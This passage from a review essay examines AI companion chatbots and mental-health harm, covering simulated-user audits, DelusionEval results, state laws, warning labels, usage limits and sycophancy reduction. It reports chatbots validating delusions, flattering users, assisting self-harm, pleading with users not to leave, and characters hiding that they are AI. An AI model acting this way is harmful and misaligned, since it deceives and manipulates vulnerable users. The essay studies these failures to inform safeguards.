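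Donated conversations can add the detail that such reports lack, but donors give up some privacy. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used chats from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. Software replaced names and other identifying details, and eight researchers then checked the excerpts by hand. The team could not reliably anonymise longer stretches of conversation, so it did not release them. Other researchers therefore can't examine the longest exchanges, where a delusion has the most time to develop.

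Brief phone surveys several times a day are better at showing the order of events. Folk and Dunn asked people about loneliness every four months, too rarely to show whether a lonely evening came before or after a long chat. Daily questions about sleep might have shown whether the 13-year-old girl with mania lost sleep before her beliefs changed. But people tend to stop answering when they become ill. If someone is monitoring the study, a sudden silence can itself be a warning sign.

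### Tests with simulated users

Another approach is to have a language model play the vulnerable user, which avoids putting patients at risk. These tests can measure how a chatbot behaves, but not how it affects a real person's self-image or friendships.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine chatbots in 810 conversations with 30 simulated users. Each user combined one of five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis or a fear of abandonment, with one of six aims, such as getting the chatbot to confirm a belief. Another model scored the chatbots' behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

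Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average score, at 1.02 (lower is better), followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, while Grok 4 had the worst. Scores were worst with users who had psychosis or mania, and they worsened as conversations went on. Because Claude models had played the users and done the scoring, the researchers retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose to 1.9, which was still better than any other chatbot's original score, but they did not retest the others this way.

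The scores don't measure how often real users receive harmful replies, because the researchers instructed the simulated users to try to provoke unsafe behaviour. Each conversation ended once the simulated user succeeded or after ten exchanges, so it was much shorter than the history of someone who has talked to a companion for a year.

DelusionEval instead gives a chatbot up to 20 messages from a real user's conversation, asks for the next reply, and checks that reply for 16 behaviours. The table gives the percentage of replies that showed each behaviour, in conversations the researchers chose because the original chatbot had behaved badly.

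| Source of the reply | Delusional | Sycophantic | Personal bond | Assisting harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversation | 86.2% | 62.2% | 67.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o in the test | 50.3% | 35.5% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 in the test | 15.6% | about 21% | 11.1% | under 1% |

GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet it did much better in the test, partly because the researchers had selected its worst replies, which it would not always repeat. The test also left out features of the real product, such as memory of other conversations. The fairest way to measure progress is therefore to compare the two tested models, between which delusional replies fell from 50.3% to 15.6%. Progress was uneven across companies, and a version of Grok 4.20 still gave delusional replies about 70% of the time.

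Longer histories made some behaviour worse. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A test with short conversations could therefore make a companion look safer than it is. But DelusionEval always continues with the original messages, so it can't show whether better replies would have calmed the user or kept the conversation from getting that far.

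### How well simulated users match real ones

In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, 27 clinicians gave the simulated exchanges an average of 4.15 out of 5 for realism and called only 1% clearly artificial. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes another such test, cautions that clinicians giving these ratings may be comparing the exchanges with therapy sessions, even though people tend to be much more direct with a chatbot than with a therapist. Models may be no better at judging realism, since *PSI-Bench* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' and experts' ratings of simulated patients showed opposite trends.

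Comparisons with real people's behaviour are more informative. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulated users carry out the same customer-service tasks. The best simulated user scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index of similarity to human users, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The simulated users were too cooperative and rarely expressed frustration. If this also applies to mental health, a simulated user might readily agree to call a doctor when a real person with mania would keep arguing. Instructing the simulated user to provoke the chatbot may counteract this, but it could also make the simulated user more hostile than most real ones.

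Simulated patients are also too alike. *The Average Patient* (2026) had 17 models fill in psychiatric questionnaires as patients and compared them with real people who had the same total scores. It measured variety by adding up the differences between two respondents' answers, much as Li and colleagues did for personality traits. Real people differed from one another 1.5 to 11 times as much as the simulated patients did. On depression and anxiety questionnaires, excluding thoughts of self-harm, the models reported every symptom in at least 99% of high-scoring forms, compared with 47% to 62% for real people.

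A chatbot that recognises a textbook patient may miss a man who has delusions of grandeur but still sleeps well and goes to work. Basing simulated users on real cases should help, and *Lost in Delusion* (2026) drew on 40 published sources about users with delusions. But published cases tend to be dramatic, so less dramatic ones may still be missing. *SimAI* (2026) reports that its 42 simulated users exposed failures similar to those that psychologists had found by playing vulnerable users themselves, but it has not yet compared the simulated users with real ones.

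More detailed instructions can make simulated users more useful. *SimulatorArena* (2025) found that simulators based on detailed user profiles could be an effective, cheap substitute for people when evaluating AI assistants. In *The Average Patient*, giving the model a real person's pattern of symptoms restored half to two-thirds of the variety missing from simulated interviews.

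## Whether warnings, usage limits and less agreeable chatbots help

Lawmakers have mostly relied on reminders that a chatbot is not human, but the evidence suggests that these do little. The experimental evidence is stronger for making chatbots less sycophantic and for telling people when someone has instructed a chatbot to persuade them. Time limits, age limits and crisis referrals are plausible, but hardly anyone has measured how they affect companion users.

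### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, so it probably applies to general assistants such as ChatGPT. The reminder rule in the New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025) is broader in that it protects adults as well as children. Two law firms describe the rest of New York's law, Fenwick in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* and Manatt in *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

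| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| First notice that the chatbot is not human | If a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and for all users known to be minors | At the start of a conversation, but no more than once a day |
| Repeated reminders | At least every three hours, with advice to take a break, for known minors only | At least every three hours, for everyone |
| Crisis referrals | Operators must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services | Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to crisis services |
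| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

An early version of California's bill was stricter than the final law. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. This might have covered companions that plead with users not to leave, a tactic that kept people talking longer in the farewell experiments. The final law has no such rule. According to a later analysis by the California Legislature, amendments also limited the three-hour reminders to known minors and replaced outside audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some supporters as a result.

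Few users will see a reminder that appears after three hours. The Character.AI users in the survey by Zhang and colleagues probably averaged around half an hour a day. The 13-year-old girl who talked to a chatbot for five hours a night would have seen the reminder two hours before she stopped, but in California only if the company knew her age.

### Reminders that the chatbot is a machine

These reminders are meant to stop users from trusting a chatbot, or growing attached to it, as if it were a person. The closest test so far is *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), in which 2,610 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that took their side. Some saw a banner throughout the chat that read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The banner had no detectable effect on their trust in the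 chatbot, how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. This agrees with the earlier finding that labelling a reply as AI-written did not reduce its influence.

The most likely reason is that people already know they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. At least 98% of them knew it was an AI, even in the group that saw no label. Companion users usually know too. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a "dual consciousness", in which users feel close to a chatbot while knowing it can't truly care for them.

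No published study seems to have tested the reminders on people who already had a companion. A message that interrupts a long conversation might get someone to go to bed even if it tells them nothing new, but testing a banner in a short chat can't show whether that happens. The wording may also matter. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a friendly chatbot strengthened people's belief that AI is conscious, and a reminder that the chatbot is "not human" doesn't contradict that belief. *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026) reports that New York's reminder must also say that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", but the enacted section doesn't require this.

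Celeste Campos-Castillo and Linnea Laestadius, who study media and public health, argue that reminding isolated users that a chatbot isn't human could hurt them. Campos-Castillo says users may confide more in something they know isn't human, and that confiding strengthens attachment. She also expects the reminders to sadden some users. She is most concerned that a user with no one else might consider suicide as a way to join the chatbot. UWM's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* quotes her as saying that one young person who died by suicide expressed such a wish in a final message.

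That message doesn't show that a reminder contributed to the death. The argument about confiding is also hard to reconcile with the point that users already know, because a reminder would then give them no new reason to confide. Reminders seem more likely to cause sadness, since a widow can know that her companion is a program and still not want to hear it while she is talking about her husband. According to UWM, the researchers think the risk probably depends on the subject of the conversation, but a reminder set for every three hours appears whatever the subject is.

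Labels should be more useful where people are deceived, as the volunteers in the romance-fraud experiment were. The app should provide the label, because a chatbot may not disclose that it is an AI. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) found that models playing a character were less likely to disclose this when their instructions described the character at greater length.

### Warnings about flattery and persuasion

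Two other groups in the banner experiment saw stronger warnings. One group read that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong, and the other also read that such validation had been shown to harm relationships and wellbeing. Both warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less (d = 0.11 to 0.18) and feel less inclined to use it again. But people felt just as understood by it, and neither warning reliably changed how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

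The warnings may still have helped a little. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance that the smallest effect worth caring about was 0.15 standard deviations. Either warning could have reduced people's sense of being in the right by up to about 0.2, so the results don't rule out a worthwhile benefit. The stronger warning is unlikely to have increased willingness to repair the relationship by more than 0.09.

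Knowing about flattery protected the simulated users in the mathematical models much better, because they could estimate how often it happened. A banner warning that a chatbot "may" agree too readily doesn't show users whether the chatbot is flattering them now, or by how much, so they can easily decide that this time it simply agrees with them.

Specific information about a chatbot's instructions works better than a general AI label. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, the chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with an AI label. A third group also saw the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. Their opinions moved by only 6.3 points, and they argued back more.

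This is good evidence for disclosing a campaign's purpose, at least in a single conversation about politics. The EU AI Act rule that the experiment tested, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI, but it does not require them to disclose a campaign's purpose. Applying the idea to companions involves some guesswork, because a companion may have no instruction to persuade anyone. A company could tell users that it trains its chatbot to keep them talking, but nobody has tested whether this would make the chatbot's pleas to stay less effective. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that people may get used to such notices and that a company could lie in them.

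### Time limits

Limiting use should reduce the number of flattering or manipulative messages a person receives, and leave more time for sleep and friends. Most of the research on usage limits concerns technology other than chatbots. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) traces time limits, lockouts and delayed access to work on social media and digital wellbeing. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) cites a six-week field experiment with 280 people, in which a short wait before an app opened, with the option to cancel, reduced openings by 57%.

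A pause like that interrupts habitual use, such as opening an app while waiting for a bus. It might be much less effective for someone who wants comfort after an argument and is willing to wait ten seconds for it. People can also open a companion app less often without spending less time on it, because one visit can last all evening.

The best evidence that using chatbots less can help is an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which people who gave up ChatGPT for two weeks became less lonely. But they stopped completely and had mostly used it for practical tasks, so it is still unknown whether a daily limit would help heavy companion users. Limiting the length of each conversation might be worthwhile even if total use stayed the same, because chatbots in the DelusionEval test handled suicidal messages worse after a long history.

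### Age limits and the sale of Character.AI

Character.AI set one of the strictest limits in 2025 by stopping users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes the company as calling its measures "extraordinary steps". There seem to be no published measurements of how the change affected those teenagers. Some may have slept more or seen more of their friends, while others may have moved to ChatGPT or lied about their age.

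OpenAI restricts teenagers' use without excluding them. Koh (2026), in *mandate age checks on ai chatbots to protect minors*, describes ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 19 August 2026 to filter out content that promotes self-harm, violence and eating disorders. If OpenAI's system classifies a registered user as under 18, it automatically moves them to a teen account. The value of this safeguard depends on how often the system is right, and it may easily miss a lonely 16-year-old who writes like an adult.

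US states have introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety, according to Ambrose's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Ambrose argues that age checks and blanket bans have already proved ineffective on social media, and prefers parental controls and targeted safeguards. But parental controls can fail too. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* mentions a test of ChatGPT in which two of four linked parent accounts received no warning about deliberately high-risk conversations, though four accounts are too few to estimate a failure rate.

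Character.AI's limits now depend on a new owner. In October, the company announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had filed for bankruptcy, citing legal, regulatory and operational difficulties, and would close the platform if no suitable buyer came forward. On 2 December, it named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The company says the platform will keep running and the buyer is committed to its safety standards. The sale still faced a court hearing in December, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

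Giella reports that the proposed terms of the sale also covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Attorneys general from 41 states and Washington, D.C., objected, partly because they say a buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data. Age limits on new conversations do not protect the records of old ones, and a record of a teenager's fears or desires would be useful to anyone who wanted to manipulate them.

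### Crisis referrals

A crisis referral, such as a message with a suicide hotline's number, is meant to connect a user in danger with a person who can help. Referrals are a sensible minimum, but there is little evidence on whether companion users follow them. The chatbots in the delusional-spiral logs often failed to suggest outside help, though we can't tell from the logs how many users would have called a hotline if the chatbots had always suggested help.

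From July 2027, California's law will require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. But that number could rise because more users are suicidal, because detection has improved, or because the system flags harmless text such as song lyrics. The reports would be more useful if they also included how many users contacted a crisis service and what the chatbot wrote after the referral, since a hotline number does little good if the chatbot then goes back to agreeing that life is hopeless.

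The referral rules in both states concern suicide and self-harm, so they would not apply to many delusional spirals. A man who believes he has reached enlightenment may be in serious danger without ever mentioning suicide.

### Less agreeable chatbots

Reducing sycophancy changes what the chatbot tells people, so it doesn't depend on users noticing a warning and acting on it. OpenAI withdrew its most sycophantic update to GPT-4o, and Anthropic says sycophancy has declined with each generation of its models. GPT-5.4 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o in the DelusionEval test. However, these measurements cover only the chatbots' behavior, not its effects on users.

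The best evidence that less agreeable chatbots benefit users comes from the three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, in which a neutral chatbot left people slightly more satisfied with their social lives than a sycophantic one did. The neutral chatbot presented several perspectives without explicitly agreeing or disagreeing. The difference would probably be even smaller if the chatbot it was compared with were less sycophantic. In their paper on warnings, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that chatbots could ask questions to help users think a problem through before validating them, which is plausible but untested.

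Users may not welcome these changes. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people trusted an objective version of a chatbot about half a point less on a five-point scale than the ordinary version, and rated it lower on respect. They did not rate the ordinary version significantly differently from two openly sycophantic ones, perhaps because the ordinary version was already quite sycophantic. Users may therefore dislike losing flattery, even if they would gain little from more of it. A company that acts alone risks losing customers to a more flattering competitor, which is an argument for common standards.

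Developers could also train a chatbot to avoid compliments without stopping it from agreeing with a user's harsh view of herself. Self-verification theory suggests that this agreement is more harmful than praise. Tests of sycophancy should therefore include users who judge themselves too harshly as well as users who think they are always right.

### Grief after a companion changes

A safeguard can cause distress if it changes a companion that someone is attached to. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by De Freitas and colleagues of 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two major updates. The first was in February 2023, when Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay, including for adult subscribers outside Italy, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. The second was in August 2025, when OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which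 users reportedly found colder and less sycophantic.

The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forum. Some users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts that expressed this loss, about 20% in the Replika forum and 15% in the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope".

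The timing makes it very likely that the updates caused the change in posts, but the size of the harm is unclear. Angry users have more reason to post than satisfied ones, and people who write on these forums are probably more attached than most users. Some of the negative posts about GPT-5 may have been ordinary complaints about a new product. De Freitas points out that the study measured language and did not assess anyone clinically.

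The grief shows that attachment leaves people vulnerable to a company's decisions, including well-meant ones. De Freitas describes the same vulnerability, but says that attachment to an AI is not a problem in itself and can give people a sense of security. The updates may still have been right, because a user may miss a chatbot that was bad for him, and the distress may pass while the benefit lasts. The study followed the forums for only a month, so its results don't cover longer-term effects.

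Companies could probably reduce the distress by announcing changes early and making them gradually. OpenAI advertised GPT-5 in advance, and its users reacted more mildly than Replika's did, but Replika's users also had more intimate relationships to lose, so the notice may not be the reason. Character.AI's bankruptcy announcement told users how to export their data and where to find support. Neither measure has been tested on people losing a companion, though researchers could have surveyed Character.AI's teenage users, who lost open-ended chat in 2025.
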